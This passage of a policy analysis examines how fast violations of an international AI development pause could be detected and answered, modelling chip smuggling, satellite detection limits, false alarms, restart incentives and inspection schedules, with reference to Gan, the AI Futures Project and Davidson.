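A follower restricted to hidden chips could be slower. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's post *additional research for plan a* says the project estimates that a competent Chinese effort could divert 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. If the leader owns most of the world's chips, that is not far below the strength of Gan's follower. But a hidden stock would not double every six months unless the smuggling continued. If inspectors could keep declared chips out of the violator's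 hands, its catch-up time would hardly shrink during the pause. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about Plan A reports the view that a project on smuggled chips could not keep up with openly run projects, and that about 99 per cent of AI computing is in large data centres that states could declare. Gan's shrinking window is therefore most relevant to a government that takes over its own declared data centres, which is fast but hard to hide.

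Better algorithms would leave less time to respond. They would let a violator do more with the chips it has, which shortens the catch-up time, and use a smaller building, which lengthens the detection delay. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the computing needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden sites is the first control to fail, while tracking new chips and supervising known ones remain workable. More efficient chips also make hidden sites harder to find. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts and that performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold each year. If that continued and the violator could get the newest chips, the same computing power would need only about 12 megawatts after five years, the length of Plan A's pause, which is close to the 10-megawatt limit of reliable satellite detection.

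Gan already allows for AI that speeds up AI research, in that the same computing power produces ten times as much progress at the top of the capability scale as at the bottom. Lengthening the full-speed run from 18 months to 36 barely changes the catch-up time after two years, which becomes 5.80 months. Faster growth in research capacity has a much larger effect. If computing power doubled every three months, cooperation would break down in month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

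A leader that can restart quickly gains time, but it can also cheat more easily. In Gan's main case, the follower always has 12 months to respond to a secret advance by the leader. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, cooperation may end in month 12.4. The law can also slow the restart. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, so a leader that waited out the notice before restarting would use up its entire initial window.

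The leader might also not want to restart. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, full-speed development carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, which rises to 80 per cent if both countries race. Gan finds that at these risk levels the leader would rather fall behind than race, and a follower that knew this would not fear being caught. The threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

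### The cost of deciding too quickly

None of these calculations includes a false finding, but Gan's payoffs allow an estimate of the loss from one. Suppose the leader restarts on a suspicion. If the suspicion is right, the leader gets 1.0 instead of the 0.6 it would get by waiting, a gain of 0.4. If it is wrong and the innocent follower responds by racing, the leader gets 1.0 instead of 2.5, a loss of 1.5. Restarting is then worthwhile only if the leader is more than 79 per cent sure that the suspicion is right.

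This standard is hard to meet. In the earlier example of 200 sites checked weekly, an alarm confirmed by a second independent test would have only about a 44 per cent chance of being true if one site cheated that year. A third test of the same quality would raise the chance to about 99 per cent. An inspectorate that had to report before the third test would be wrong more often than right. The threshold would fall if the leader lost more by waiting, and rise if a race were more dangerous than Gan's payoffs imply.

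A shorter deadline is also more likely to pass before the case is resolved. If the accused state is then presumed guilty, an honest state with poor records can lose by default, whereas a presumption of innocence would let a guilty state avoid a finding by stalling.

The conflict is easier to manage if the agreement sets different deadlines for different responses. The first alarm can trigger a freeze on deleting records, and moderate evidence can then trigger a precautionary pause. The investigators and the council can then take their 90 days without using up the response window. With weekly checks and a pause on the tenth day after an alarm, the violator would have at most 17 days of work instead of 107. The leader would restart only after a full finding. This works only at known sites and if the government agrees to switch off the chips.

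### Staying inside the window

Gan suggests a response standard that becomes stricter over time. Checks could be quarterly in the first year, monthly in the second and weekly after that, and the periods for the investigation and the vote could shorten too. The parties should agree on this schedule at the start, since a government that later planned to cheat would oppose every change. But in Gan's example, the monitoring needed for deterrence more than doubles in two years, and by then neither country would pay for it. Cooperation could last at least until month 31.8 if inspections cost half as much, but it could not start if they cost twice as much.

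A shorter agreement allows a slower response. On Gan's figures, a nine-month response is quick enough throughout any pause of up to about 19 months, and if the pause is shorter than the catch-up time, the leader stays ahead even without detection. But renewing the agreement does not restore the original window, because the chips installed in the meantime remain. A short pause also leaves less time for safety research. In Gan's scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 27 per cent after a 12-month joint pause, 7 per cent after 24 months and 2.3 per cent after 36. Those figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79 per cent.

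The parties could instead lengthen the catch-up time. Halving diffusion, for example by better protecting the leader's algorithms, raises the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5 months. Secrecy about algorithms is hard to combine with Plan A, which would make research transparent so that each side could check the other. A follower would also want something in return for accepting limits that apply only to itself. Gan finds that matched safety research, in which the follower commits to as much as the leader does, would be an easier bargain. The follower would catch up just as fast, but both sides would have more to lose by cheating, and cooperation would last until month 25.5.

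Limiting the growth of computing power would most directly address the shrinking time available for a response. Tom Davidson, whose criticism of Plan A appears in *additional research for plan a*, calls the chips that accumulate during a pause "dry tinder" because a government could quickly redirect them to AI research if the agreement collapsed. The AI Futures Project replies that algorithms, unlike chips, leak to secret projects, so it would rather restrict algorithms and let computing power grow. This reply is convincing as long as inspectors control the declared chips, but Davidson is worried about what happens after they lose that control. An agreement could address part of his concern by letting each country install new chips only as fast as inspectors could bring them under supervision.
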